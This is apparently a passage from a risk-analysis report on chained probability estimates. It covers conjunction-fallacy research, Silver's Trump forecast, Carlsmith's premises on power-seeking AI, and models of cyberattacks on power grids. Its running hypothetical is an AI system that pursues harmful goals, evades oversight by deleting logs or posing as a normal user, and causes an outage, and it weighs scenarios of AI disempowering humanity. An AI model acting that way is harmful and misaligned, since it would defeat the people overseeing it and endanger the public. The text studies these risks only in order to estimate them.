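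The experiment with the scenario closest to an AI attack took place at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982, with 115 participants, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability that Russia would invade Poland and the suspension would also happen. The average estimates (geometric means) were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events, so adding a required event more than tripled the estimate.

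Tversky and Kahneman attribute this to a plausible cause making the scenario too convincing. The numbers fit equally well if the first group's estimate was too low because its members didn't think of an invasion, and the detailed story corrected that omission. The two averages can't both be right, but we can't tell from them which one is wrong.

The same uncertainty would affect a panel on AI attacks. Experts who read a vivid account of an AI system stealing credentials, hiding from its monitors and shutting down a grid may rate that scenario as more probable than other experts rate any AI-started outage. Asking directly for the probability of an outage avoids multiplication, but the answer can still depend on how much of the scenario the question includes.

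Small changes to a question can also remove most of the error. Asked about a made-up health survey, 65% of 147 students gave a higher percentage for men who were over 55 and had had a heart attack than for all men who had had a heart attack. The rate fell to 31% when students first had to estimate the share of men over 55, to 25% when the question asked for numbers out of 100 men instead of percentages, and to 11% with both changes. These prompts resemble a chained estimate, which requires the analyst to consider the parts before the whole.

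Tversky and Kahneman acknowledge that they designed their problems to produce errors, so the high error rates don't show how often people overestimate chains in general. Costello and Watts (2017), in *Explaining High Conjunction Fallacy Rates*, note that the fallacy occurs in 80% or more of judgments for some events and very rarely for others. Beyth-Marom (1981), in *The Subjective Probability of Conjunctions*, compared repeated events with unique ones, and causally linked events with unlinked ones. Her results suggest that people use different strategies in different situations, so no single correction could fit every chain.

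### How the list of possibilities changes the answer

An analyst can also divide an event into alternative causes, any one of which would be enough to produce it. Engineers do this with a fault tree, a diagram that sorts the possible causes of a failure into categories. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) tested how people judge these diagrams, using trees with four to eight branches for a car that fails to start.

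Fischhoff and colleagues report that people barely noticed what was missing from a fault tree. People also judged a branch more important when it was presented as two separate branches, although adding detail within the existing branches had little effect. The first result supports the part of Yudkowsky's charge that concerns alternative routes. Both the reader of a five-stage list and the analyst who wrote it may fail to notice that accidental outages are missing.

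The second result points to an error in the other direction. *Support Theory* (Tversky and Koehler, 1994) proposes that people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves, so an event seems more likely when its description names more possibilities. In the paper's experiments, people judged a hypothesis more probable when its components were listed and less probable when the components of the alternative were listed. The probabilities people give to separate possibilities also tend to add up to more than the probability they give to the event that contains them all.

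For the oversight stage, two fair-sounding questions could therefore get different answers. The first is how likely a system is to evade oversight by deleting logs, by imitating a normal user or in some other way. The second is how likely it is to evade oversight instead of being caught by an employee, an automated alert or an outside auditor. Support theory predicts a higher estimate for the first. It also strengthens the complaint that people can reach a large total by listing many routes to disaster.

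People's probability judgments may be inconsistent even for a yes-or-no question. Support theory implies that the judged probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 100%, but Idson, Krantz and colleagues found totals both above and below 100% in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*. An analyst can check for this by asking one group how likely a system is to evade oversight and another group how likely it is to be stopped.

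Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, found a related bias towards giving each listed event the same probability. If the analyst lists only "stopped" and "not stopped", an equal share is 50%. Splitting "stopped" into "stopped first by a person" and "stopped first by a program" reduces that share to 33%. Listing a stage's failures separately can therefore lower the estimated probability of its success.

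### Why a product can still be too low

A chained estimate avoids the error in Bar-Hillel's experiment because nobody has to guess the result of the multiplication. Errors in the individual stage probabilities can still distort it, and they compound when every probability is too high or every one is too low.

If six stages each have a true conditional probability of 90%, the chance that all six occur is 0.9^6, or 53%. A cautious analyst who rates each stage at 75% would get 0.75^6, or 18%. Each stage's estimate is only a sixth too low, but the final estimate is about a third of the true value.

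A tendency to give answers close to 50% would have this effect. *What can we learn from the fifties?* (Gouret, 2015) describes a robust finding that too many people answer exactly 50% when surveys ask them for probabilities. Some of them may mean that they don't know, but in a chain their answer is still multiplied as one half.

The same pull towards 50% can make a person's direct estimate for a whole chain too high and the product of their stage estimates too low. Suppose a person moves every probability three-eighths of the way towards 50%, so that 90% becomes 75%. The table applies this invented rule to several chains.

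| Chain | True probability | Whole chain judged at once | Product of the judged stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six stages at 90% | 53% | 52% | 18% |
| Six stages at 50% | 1.6% | 20% | 1.6% |
| Six stages at 30% | 0.07% | 19% | 0.28% |
| Running example with the common factor | 1.15% | 19% | 2.3% |

In the last three rows, judging the whole chain gives a far higher answer than multiplying, because the pull acts directly on a small probability. In the first row, the whole chain has a probability near 50%, so the pull hardly matters. In the running example, the product is too high because the pull raises the estimate for harmful goals from 10% to 25%, which outweighs the reductions at later stages.

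The rule is too simple to be a theory of judgment. The forecasters in Istanbul gave figures well below 1% on a scale that allowed such answers, so people don't always raise their estimates of rare events to 20%. A pull towards 50% also cannot explain why people preferred a 48% gamble to a 50% one, but anchoring on the 90% chance of success in a single draw can explain this preference.

### How strong is the pull?

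An experiment in Tversky and Kahneman's 1974 article happens to involve the same two figures as the six-stage example, 90% and 75%. One group was asked about 24 quantities, such as the air distance from New Delhi to Peking. For each, they named a value that they thought had a 90% chance of being too high, or one with a 90% chance of being too low. A second group saw the first group's typical values and gave the odds that each was too high or too low. If both ways of asking had produced the same beliefs, the second group would have answered 9 to 1. Their median answer was 3 to 1, or 75%.

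These results are weaker evidence of cautious figures than they seem, because the first group's 90% was too high. Outcomes to which that group gave a 10% chance occurred 24% of the time, so those it considered 90% likely occurred only 76% of the time. The second group gave an average of 34% to outcomes that occurred 26% of the time, which is equivalent to giving 66% to outcomes that occurred 74% of the time.

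If six independent stages each had the second group's average error, their product would be 8% instead of 16%, half the true value. With the first group's error, the product would be 53% instead of 19%, nearly three times too high. Both errors concern the same 24 quantities and differ mainly in how the experimenters asked about them. The second group's moderate pull towards the middle is more relevant, because most people who make a chained estimate also write down a probability for a stated event. But this error is much smaller than the fall from 90% to 75% suggests.

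Yudkowsky also claims that people do not condition far enough on earlier stages. Some laboratory evidence supports the broader claim that people revise their estimates too little in response to evidence. Suppose an urn holds red and white balls, two-thirds of one color and one-third of the other, and someone draws four red balls and one white. If the two colors were equally likely to be the majority beforehand, the correct odds that the urn is mostly red are 8 to 1. Tversky and Kahneman report that people's answers to such problems are far less extreme than the correct odds, a result that researchers have repeated many times. An analyst with the same tendency would adjust the estimates for later stages too little for the fact that a system had already gained access to a power company.

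People can also revise too much. In another experiment, participants knew that 70% of a group were engineers and 30% lawyers, or the reverse. Without further information, they used these shares correctly. After reading a description of a man that gave no information about his profession, they ignored the shares and put the chance that he was an engineer at 50% in both cases. Participants in these experiments received actual evidence, whereas an analyst has to imagine that the early stages have occurred, so the results don't test Yudkowsky's more specific claim that imagined evidence changes beliefs less than observed evidence.

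### Whether decomposition improves accuracy

Direct answers have errors too, so biases in the individual estimates don't settle whether splitting a question is worthwhile. *Judgmental Decomposition*, a paper on when the technique works, notes that research had generally presented it as useful and low-risk since the decision theorist Howard Raiffa recommended it in 1968. Earlier studies found it especially effective for problems with uncertain values, but those problems concerned amounts. A method that helps people estimate an amount may not help them estimate the probability of a rare event.

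Kleinmuntz, Fennema and Peecher (1996), in *Conditioned Assessment of Subjective Probabilities*, compared direct and decomposed estimates of probabilities. In two experiments, graduate business students assessed 32 general-knowledge questions, both directly and with the help of a related event. The students repeated the questionnaire to show how much each person's answers varied, and a scoring rule measured their accuracy. The decomposed answers were more reliable and more accurate, which Kleinmuntz and colleagues attribute to smaller random errors.

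This is good evidence for decomposition, but their method did not multiply a series of required stages. It used a related event B to estimate the probability of A:

P(A) = P(B) × P(A given B) + P(not B) × P(A given not B)

For example, suppose half of all companies monitor their systems closely and the rest monitor them loosely. If a system evades close monitoring 10% of the time and loose monitoring 50% of the time, its overall chance of evading monitoring is 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 50% = 30%. If the 10% should have been 20%, the answer rises only to 35%, because that figure applies to half the cases. In a chained estimate, doubling any factor doubles the final answer. The formula also includes the cases where B doesn't occur, which a chain leaves out.

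Random errors matter less than shared ones in a chain. *The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition* (Ravinder, Kleinmuntz and Dyer, 1988) derives a formula for the random error of a decomposed estimate from the characteristics of its components, and compares it with the error of a direct estimate. Suppose six stage probabilities are each typically wrong by a factor of 1.2. If the errors are independent and as likely to be high as low, they partly cancel, and the product is typically wrong by a factor of about 1.2^√6, or 1.6. If all six are too low by that factor, as in the example with 75% and 90%, the product is too low by a factor of 1.2^6, or about 3.

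Multiplying can therefore be the better method if direct answers are very inconsistent and the errors in the stages are mostly random. It becomes less accurate as more of the error comes from a bias that affects every stage. Averaging many experts' estimates reduces their random errors, but it can't remove a bias they all share.

### From general knowledge to AI attacks

Many of these participants were students, and the questions on accuracy had known answers. The internists and forecasters also committed the conjunction fallacy despite their professional knowledge, which is a reason not to dismiss the results as limited to students. But neither group was multiplying stage probabilities. The doctors ranked symptoms by intuition, and an expert with a written definition of each stage and time to calculate might do better.

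The known answers are harder to replace. Researchers found that 74% of outcomes rated at 66% occurred, which they could measure because they could look up distances and other facts. They can't look up answers about AI systems that have harmful goals and access to a power company. At most, they can test the same experts on related questions with known answers, such as how often a model completes an attack on a cyber range. If the experts' estimates were too close to the middle of the scale, an analyst could correct their estimates for the capability stage with some confidence. Using the same correction for harmful goals would assume that people make similar mistakes about software skills and motives.

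Inconsistency is easier to detect than inaccuracy, because the analyst doesn't need to know the true probability. An analyst could randomly divide a panel into three groups, much as the experimenters in Istanbul used two. The first group would estimate the chance of any AI-started attack above the harm threshold, the second the chance of such an attack that passes through all five stages, and the third the conditional probability of each stage. If the second group's estimate were higher than the first's, the panel would have made the same error as the forecasters. If the product of the third group's estimates were far below the second group's estimate, the two methods would have given very different probabilities for the same event, and the analyst would need outside evidence to decide which was closer to the truth.

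## Published forecasts built as chains, and how they fared

In August 2015, Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination for US president. He argued that Trump had to get through six stages: an early free-for-all, heightened scrutiny, the first votes in Iowa and New Hampshire, the winnowing of the field, the accumulation of delegates, and the endgame. He gave Trump at most a 50% chance of surviving each stage, and 0.5^6 is about 1.6%.

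By mid-March 2016, Trump had passed the first four stages. Two more stages at 50% would have left him with a 25% chance, but Yudkowsky pointed out that prices on prediction markets, where people bet on future events, implied 74%. Probabilities of about 90% and 80% for the last two stages would give a figure like that. Trump won the nomination.

Silver had moved away from his chain before then. *The One Huuuuuge Thing Donald Trump Taught Nate Silver About Big Data* (Morris, 2016) reports that Silver was giving Trump 12 or 13% in early January. Even if Trump had already passed two stages, the other four stages, at 50% each, would have given only 6%. In a post-mortem that May, Silver wrote that his percentages were subjective odds, not the output of a statistical model. He had little data for a model because the current nomination process dates only from 1972. *We didn’t just get unlucky* (2016),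 an online discussion of the post-mortem, quotes a passage in which he said that 2% had been too low but that 10 or 15% would have been "entirely appropriate".

A simpler calculation gives a similar figure. Silver counted six or eight earlier candidates he considered comparable to Trump, all of whom had lost. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for small samples, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to that record, which gives a chance of 1 in 8 (12.5%) or 1 in 10 (10%). This estimate rests on an equally sceptical view of candidates like Trump, but it is six to eight times as high as the product of the six stages. The chain would have given 10 to 15% if each stage had been assigned a probability of about 70%.

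In *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened* (2016), the political forecaster Sam Wang objected that Silver's revised figure was high enough to reduce the embarrassment and low enough to stay credible, and that Silver would probably not have revised anything if Trump had lost. Wang, who relied on polls, argued in *Did data journalism lose* (2016) that a forecaster could have recognised Trump as a serious contender at some point between July 2015 and January 2016.

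### What one surprise can show

Events with a 2% chance happen one time in fifty, so Silver's forecast could have been sound even though Trump won. Trump's victory is evidence against 2% only relative to another forecast. If someone else had said 12%, the victory would favour that forecast over Silver's by a factor of six, because 12% is six times 2%. A reader who had thought Silver's figure ten times as credible as 12% should still slightly prefer Silver's.

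The market odds can be used to test a more specific claim, that once Trump had passed four stages, he would have no better than an even chance at each of the last two. By this test the chain does look wrong, but the comparison isn't entirely fair. Bettors in March knew how Trump had passed those stages and how strong his rivals still were. In August, Silver had to average over every way Trump might pass them, including ways that would have left him weaker.

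Silver could have checked his figure in August by applying the same chain to the rest of the field. Giving each of the roughly 16 candidates a 50% chance at each of six stages would put their combined chance of winning at only 25%, although one of them was almost certain to win. At least one candidate must therefore have had a better than 50% chance per stage. An analyst of AI attacks cannot make this check, because there may be no attack.

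### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known chained estimate about AI comes from Joe Carlsmith's 2021 report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, written at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. Carlsmith estimated the chance that, by 2070, AI systems would seek power that nobody intended them to have and so cause an existential catastrophe, meaning the permanent destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

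The report concerns systems with three properties, which the table calls "advanced systems". They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or persuasion. They make and carry out plans to achieve objectives. When planning, they take realistic account of what they could gain from power over people.

| Premise, by 2070 | Conditional on | Probability | Product so far |
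|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Advanced systems become possible and affordable to build | – | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 1 | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek unintended power are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 1–2 | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do great damage, for example over $1 trillion in total | 1–3 | 65% | 14% |
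| 5. This power-seeking permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 1–4 | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 1–5 | 95% | 5.1% |

Summaries can easily lose the conditions. *Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023), a blog post about the method, describes the fourth premise only as systems encountering inputs that lead them to try to seek power, but Carlsmith's premise also requires enormous damage. Without that requirement, his 65% looks strangely low, since it already assumes that safe systems are much harder to build. Leaving out the damage also makes the 40% for the fifth premise easier to misjudge, because that estimate applies to a world in which AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage and people have had a chance to react.

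The first four premises multiply to 13.5%, a published chained estimate of the chance of mass harm that AI systems start themselves. It doesn't measure the risk of an infrastructure attack, because a $10 billion attack on a power grid would fall far below the fourth premise's trillion-dollar threshold, and damage on that scale need not involve infrastructure.

In May 2022, Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%. Fairly small increases in the premises' probabilities can double the product. For example, raising the first five from 65, 80, 40, 65 and 40% to 75, 92, 46, 75 and 46% gives 10.4%. Carlsmith treated the original figure as imprecise and gave a range of 0.1% to 40%.

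### Is survival the outcome that needs a chain?

Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, argues in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2021) that Carlsmith's 5% estimate is much too low. He worries that the number of stages largely determined the answer. If an analyst tries to look reasonably uncertain about each of n stages, the product drifts towards 1 in 2^n, which is 1.6% for six stages and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% lies between them.

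Carlsmith's figures, however, range from 40% to 95%, so he did not simply write 50% for every premise. Six premises at 61% each would give the same product. The objection is stronger for his two 40% figures, on the difficulty of building safe systems and on disempowerment. If both were 80%, the result would be 20.6%.

Carlsmith also tried a version with three premises: advanced systems become possible, safe ones are much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive, and deployed dangerous systems cause the catastrophe. It again came to about 5%. This is only weak evidence that the number of stages was not driving his answer, because he already knew the result of the longer version. Soares's quick estimates were 85, 95 and 95% for the three premises, which multiply to 77%, and 85, 100, 90, 95, 95 and 100% for the six, which multiply to 69%. Doubling the number of stages lowered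 his answer by only a tenth because most of his figures were close to 100%.

Soares mainly objects to the choice of outcome. Carlsmith listed what must happen for a catastrophe, so every added uncertainty made catastrophe less likely, but Soares thinks survival is the outcome that needs many things to go right. As an example, he supposes that humanity survives only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, the technical problem is fairly easy, and researchers take the danger seriously and handle it competently. Multiplying probabilities of 50, 75 and 60% for these conditions gives a 22.5% chance of survival and a 77.5% chance of catastrophe. He says these are not his own figures, but they look just as moderate as a sceptic's.

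Carlsmith had also restated his argument in terms of survival, and got 95%. Soares replies that this version doesn't help, because in it humanity survives if any one of the premises fails. If each of six premises had a 50% chance of failing, the probability of survival would be 63 in 64. He wants analysts to write one chain for catastrophe and another for survival, and then explain why the two results differ.

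The forecaster Eli Lifland, who reviewed the report, similarly wanted more attention to the conditions for success. He thought that focusing on catastrophe led people to underrate the problem of many actors. If ten developers each have a 95% chance of avoiding a disaster and their chances are independent, the chance that all ten avoid it is about 60%. An analyst who asks how one system might cause a disaster can miss this.

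Carlsmith replied that Soares's survival chain assumes humanity needs all three conditions, which is far from certain. People might survive with less than 20 years to prepare, or a mediocre research community might solve an easy problem. If survival is certain with all three conditions and has a 30% chance otherwise, its probability is 22.5% + 77.5% × 30%, or about 46%, roughly twice what Soares's chain gives. Soares's example also leaves out alternative routes, in this case routes to survival, which makes catastrophe look more likely.

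Carlsmith also defended breaking claims into parts, because some outcomes do require several unlikely events. His example is a prediction that a particular person will win the lottery and soon afterwards be struck by lightning while a shark is eating them. Listing the stages makes it harder to overlook how much such a prediction requires. He accepted that a good list should also expose any factor that several stages share. If Trump's chances depended mainly on whether he was a very effective campaigner, the forecaster should ask about that directly, and also allow for a victory without it.

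For AI, he suggested three possible common factors: very rapid progress once AI reaches human level, widespread incompetence in society's response, and the possibility that Yudkowsky is right about things in general. He saw little real-world reason for the arrival date of advanced AI to depend on how hard the AI is to make safe. But he agreed that the fourth and fifth premises might be more strongly linked than he had allowed, because a system able to do a trillion dollars of damage might also be able to take over. Raising the probability of the fifth premise from 40% to 60% would raise the overall estimate to 7.7%.

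Soares and Carlsmith also disagreed about how much risk comes from routes the premises don't cover. Soares thought companies might deploy dangerous systems by accident even if the systems did not look attractive, or some other condition might fail in an unexpected way. Carlsmith considered such cases but doubted that they made up more than half of the risk. Even at half, they would only double his estimate, so most of the gap between 5% and 77% comes from disagreement about the premises themselves.

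### How the reviewers' answers moved together

Twelve people reviewed Carlsmith's report and gave probabilities for some or all of its premises. Their overall probabilities ranged from 0.00002%, from the philosopher David Thorstad, to more than 77%, from Soares. Half gave 2% or less, and four gave more than 10%. The table shows five of the twelve reviewers, including Leopold Aschenbrenner, Ben Levinstein and Daniel Kokotajlo.

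| Reviewer | Possible | Incentives | Hard to make safe | Great damage | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Product | Stated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% | 0.00002% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 11% | 12% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% | 30% |
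| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 44% | 65% |

Forecasters using the same six premises reached estimates that differed by a factor of millions, so a chain of stages doesn't determine the result. Comparing their probabilities for each premise does show where they disagree. Thorstad was as confident as Levinstein that advanced systems would become possible, and their totals differ mainly because of the third and fifth premises. Kokotajlo's stated total is well above the product of his stage probabilities, and he shared Soares's worry about the multiple-stage fallacy.

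*Multiple stages of fallacy* examines whether reviewers who gave one premise a high probability also gave high probabilities to others. Its author converted each probability p to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which spreads out values near 0 and 100%, and correlated the answers for each pair of premises. The correlations were mostly positive. The author suggests that general beliefs affect several answers at once. Someone who expects sudden jumps in technology may think both that safe systems will be hard to build and that a dangerous one could take over quickly.

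The author warned readers to put almost no trust in the statistics. The sample was tiny, and the correlations were not independent, so the usual significance test did not apply. The author also left out one anonymous reviewer and spread Soares's answers for combined premises over the separate ones. This makes those premises look more alike than if he had judged each one separately.

Nine reviewers gave a separate figure for all six premises. Averaging their answers to each premise and multiplying the six averages gives 5.6%. Multiplying each reviewer's own figures first and then averaging the nine products gives 11.2%. If one of the nine is right, and each is equally likely to be, 11.2% is the correct combined estimate. The 5.6% figure is too low because the first method treats the premises as independent. Much of the difference comes from the answers of two reviewers, Kokotajlo and Lifland.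 Without them, the results are 2.8% and 3.9%.

These results are relevant to combining opinions, but they don't show that any individual reviewer's product was too low. Two experts could each give consistent conditional probabilities and still disagree at every stage because they hold different views of AI. The correlations matter more for a single analyst who isn't sure which view is right, because that uncertainty affects every stage.

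### Trusting whoever predicted the surprise

*Multiple stages of fallacy* argues that surprises in the early stages should change how an analyst estimates the later ones. People usually make a chained estimate because somebody else thinks the outcome is likely. If the first few stages occur against the analyst's expectations, that is evidence for the other person's view, and the analyst should trust that person more about the remaining stages. The post compares this to a trader who loses money betting against the market on Microsoft on Monday, Walmart on Tuesday and Pfizer on Wednesday. By Thursday, the trader should hesitate to bet against the market on Boeing, even if the reasons for each bet were unrelated.

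Two hypothetical views of Trump illustrate how the argument applies to Silver's six stages. In the first, he is a strong candidate with a 90% chance of passing each stage, and in the second, he is a fad with a 40% chance. Suppose a forecaster in August 2015 gives the first view a 20% chance of being right. Each stage Trump passes makes that view more credible.

| Stage | Chance that Trump is strong, before the stage | Chance that he passes |
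|---|---|---|
| Free-for-all | 20% | 50% |
| Heightened scrutiny | 36% | 58% |
| Iowa and New Hampshire | 56% | 68% |
| Winnowing | 74% | 77% |
| Delegate accumulation | 86% | 83% |
| Endgame | 94% | 87% |

The forecaster starts with the same 50% as Silver, but the six conditional probabilities multiply to 11%, within the range that Silver later considered reasonable. After four stages, Trump's chance of passing the last two is 72%, close to the market's 74%. The same chain can therefore produce a low forecast in August and a high one in March without any change of method. The figures are invented, however, and others could have given different results, so they can't be used to determine what Silver should have believed.

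For AI, how much trust should shift depends on how much the two views' predictions differed. An analyst might start by trusting Kokotajlo and Aschenbrenner equally. Kokotajlo put the chance of advanced systems becoming possible by 2070 at 77%, and Aschenbrenner put it at 25%, so if this happens, the analyst should trust Kokotajlo's view about three times as much as Aschenbrenner's. Strong incentives to deploy the systems would change this ratio very little, because Kokotajlo gave them a 90% chance and Aschenbrenner 80%. The adjustment also assumes that someone who is right about when the systems arrive is more likely to be right about how dangerous they are. Carlsmith remarks that timing and difficulty seem unrelated, which is a reason to make the adjustment smaller.

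The post supports its argument with a theorem about logical inductors, idealised reasoners that assign probabilities to mathematical statements. If a simple process keeps producing statements and all the earlier ones prove true, the reasoner's trust in the next one approaches certainty. The theorem describes what happens as the number of statements grows without limit, so it does not determine how much trust five correct predictions deserve.

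A commenter on the post, criticising a forecast about the arrival of AI that can replace nearly all human work, argued that an analyst who multiplies stage probabilities will probably underestimate at least one of them. The commenter supposed that the analyst has a 90% chance of not underestimating the first stage, then 80, 70, 60, 55 and 50% for the later ones, as the conditions become harder to imagine. Multiplying these figures gives an 8% chance of underestimating none of the stages. The figures are guesses, and one underestimate doesn't necessarily make the whole product too low, because the estimate for another stage may be too high.

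### Ten stages to transformative AI by 2043

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), by Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders, lists ten requirements for transformative artificial general intelligence (AGI), each with a probability conditional on the earlier ones. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders define transformative AGI as AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less.

| Requirement | Probability |
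|---|---|
| Researchers invent the necessary algorithms | 60% |
| They find a way for the systems to learn faster than humans | 40% |
| Running costs fall below $25 per hour of human-equivalent work | 16% |
| Companies build cheap, high-quality robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
| Delays caused by AI itself do not derail it | 90% |
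| Wars do not derail it | 70% |
| Pandemics do not derail it | 90% |
| A severe economic depression does not derail it | 95% |

The product is 0.4%. The last five requirements multiply to 38%, so even if every technical problem were solved, the estimate could not go above that. Missing routes are only a small problem for this chain, because the definition requires robots. AI that can't do physical work can't do nearly all valuable tasks. Dependence between the stages is a bigger problem, because systems that learned faster than people might help to design cheaper chips and robots. The later probabilities must therefore assume that such help is already available.

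As of October 2026, none of the first five requirements has clearly been met. AI systems can do far more than in 2023, especially in programming and mathematics, and companies are building chips and data centres very quickly. But no system can do nearly all valuable work yet, so the cost of running one is unknown. Robots still can't do most manual jobs as cheaply as people can. None of the five possible interruptions has stopped progress so far, but any of them still could before 2043.

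If an analyst now considered the first two requirements (algorithms and learning) certain and left the others unchanged, the product would rise only to 1.7%. Treating the cost requirement as certain too would raise it to 10%. The 16% for running costs therefore has a large effect on the result, and someone who disagrees with the forecast should examine that figure first. The overall prediction can fail before 2043 if transformative AI arrives, but it can't be confirmed until that year.

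### How selection colours the record

Silver's forecast is the only one of these three whose outcome is known, and critics chose it as an example after it had failed. If Trump had lost, few people would still be discussing the six stages. Kaufman made a similar point in his reply to Yudkowsky. He wanted to see more examples of chained forecasts, and whether they had been useful, before anyone called the method a fallacy.

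Suppose that someone had used a chain to give a 2% chance to each of eight earlier candidates whom Silver considered similar to Trump. All eight lost, so the forecasts would have looked good. Adding Trump makes the record one win in nine. That still fits a 12% chance better than a 2% chance, but only by a factor of about 2.5, compared with a factor of six for Trump's victory alone.

These eight forecasts are hypothetical, and real successes are hard to find. Some forecasters report that the method works for them. One who took part in the debate over Carlsmith's report said that he had used chains of up to four stages for geopolitical questions. He thought they helped because people overestimate the chance that a suggestive event, such as a border clash, will lead to something dramatic, such as a war. Like the recollection from the Good Judgment Project, his account comes from experience but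 includes no scores comparing the chains with direct estimates.

A chained forecast that is too high is even harder to recognise. If an analyst gives an event a 10% chance and it doesn't happen, the result looks the same whether the true probability was 10% or 0.1%. Only a large set of forecasts can distinguish the two. Among 50 resolved chained forecasts of 2% each, about one event should occur if the forecasts are right, and about six if the true probability is 12%.

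Such a set should include every chain that people published before the outcomes were known, because choosing examples afterward distorts the record. Even then, it would not represent unlikely events in general. People usually write out six stages only when others take the possibility seriously, as with Trump's candidacy or an AI takeover, and those events may happen more often than the average unlikely event. An analyst can use informed people's disagreement with a low estimate to raise the figure, because that disagreement, unlike the outcome, is known beforehand.

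## Quantitative models of cyberattacks on infrastructure

Unlike the events Silver and Carlsmith forecast, which could happen only once, cyberattacks are common and follow familiar steps, so modellers can take at least some of their figures from past cases. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) is one of the first attempts to do this for attacks that use AI. Its lead authors work at SaferAI, which studies how to manage AI risk. The paper models nine kinds of attack, including sabotage at a small and at a large infrastructure company. In all nine models, the attackers are people who use AI as a tool. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) explains the method.

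### Four factors and two attacks on power companies

Each model estimates the damage that one kind of attack causes in a year:

Expected damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

For example, suppose that ten groups want to sabotage a power company, each tries once every two years, 2% of attempts succeed, and each successful attack causes $1 billion in damage. That makes five attempts a year, one success every ten years on average, and expected damage of $100 million a year.

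Murray and colleagues split an attack's probability of success into steps. They take the steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue that sorts attackers' methods under 14 aims, such as getting into a network, gaining higher privileges, moving between machines and causing damage. They include a step in a model only if failing at it would end the attack.

Murray and colleagues decided against using an attack tree, a diagram of the routes through one particular network, because no single network represents all targets, data at that level of detail are scarce, and experts might be unable to supply so many probabilities. In their paper on the method, they add that finer steps can make an estimate less accurate. Each expert may picture a different way through each step, and the combined figures may then describe no attack that could really happen. They also avoid adding a step if another step already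 covers the same failure, which guards against the padding that Yudkowsky complained about.

The typical small target is a regional electricity company with about 500,000 customers. The attackers belong to a leading state-level organisation, the second-highest of five levels on a RAND scale of hacking operations. They get in through an unknown flaw in a firewall, gain higher privileges, cross from the office network into the systems that control the equipment, and open circuit breakers at scattered points. Tens of thousands of customers lose power for hours or days. The large target is a power company that serves several US states. The attackers want to be able to switch off a large part of its grid during a future crisis and cause billions of dollars in losses.

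The table compares these models with the five stages of the running example.

| Stage in the running example | Nearest equivalent in the infrastructure models |
|---|---|
| Harmful goals | The number of hostile groups and how often each one tries |
| Capability | The groups' skill and the AI's test scores, which affect the probability of every step |
| Access | Getting into the office network and from there to the control systems |
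| Evading oversight | Evading the power company's defenders, which some of the nine models count within other steps |
| Success | Causing the outage, and the damage in dollars |

The SaferAI models have no harmful-goals stage because they begin with people who already want to attack. To reuse them for attacks started by AI systems, an analyst would have to replace the number of groups with the number of AI systems in a position to attack and the share of those that would want to. The models do not help to estimate that share.

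The attacker's goals also affect the damage. In both scenarios, the attackers hold back because they don't want to provoke full-scale retaliation. An AI system with its own goals might not be deterred by retaliation, or it might keep the power on because it runs on electricity. The damage figure for human attackers could therefore be too low or too high for an AI system.

Murray and colleagues first estimate each factor for attackers without useful AI, mostly from past incidents, and then estimate how much AI would change it. This method is also hard to apply to attacks that an AI system starts, because they have no equivalent without AI. If the original number of attackers is zero, multiplying it by any increase still gives zero.

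### Is the previous step enough?

In the chain rule, the probability of each step is conditional on all the earlier steps. Murray and colleagues argue that they need to condition each step only on the one just before it, because the whole attack fails if any step fails. If this is right, experts don't have to imagine a long series of earlier successes, which is the hardest part of a chained estimate.

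The shortcut works if a step can succeed only when all the earlier ones have. Attackers who reached the control systems would then have already entered the office network and gained the necessary privileges. The shortcut also works if success at one step doesn't imply success at the earlier ones, as long as knowing about those earlier steps wouldn't further change the expert's estimate for the next one.

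But the reason that Murray and colleagues give doesn't guarantee either condition. In every chained estimate, the outcome requires all the stages, and the stages can still be related in any way. Suppose an attack has three steps, A, B and C, and needs all of them. A and C both succeed if the same coin lands heads, and B succeeds if a second coin does. The attack succeeds when both coins land heads, so its true probability is 1/4. The shortcut gives:

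P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given B) = 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/8

This is half the true value, because B's success doesn't change the probability that the first coin landed heads. If C instead needed the first coin to land tails, the attack could never succeed, but the shortcut would still give 1/8. The shortcut can therefore underestimate or overestimate the attack's chance of success.

The common-factor example, in which a quarter of systems are strong, shows how large the error could be in a longer chain. Multiplying the five separate probabilities gave 0.18%, and the true figure was 1.15%. Conditioning each stage only on the previous one gives:

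10% × 50% × 53.5% × 46.9% × 52.5% = 0.66%

The shortcut more than triples the estimate, but the result is still a little over half the true value. A system that has evaded oversight is probably strong, but one that has also shown its capability and gained access is even more likely to be strong.

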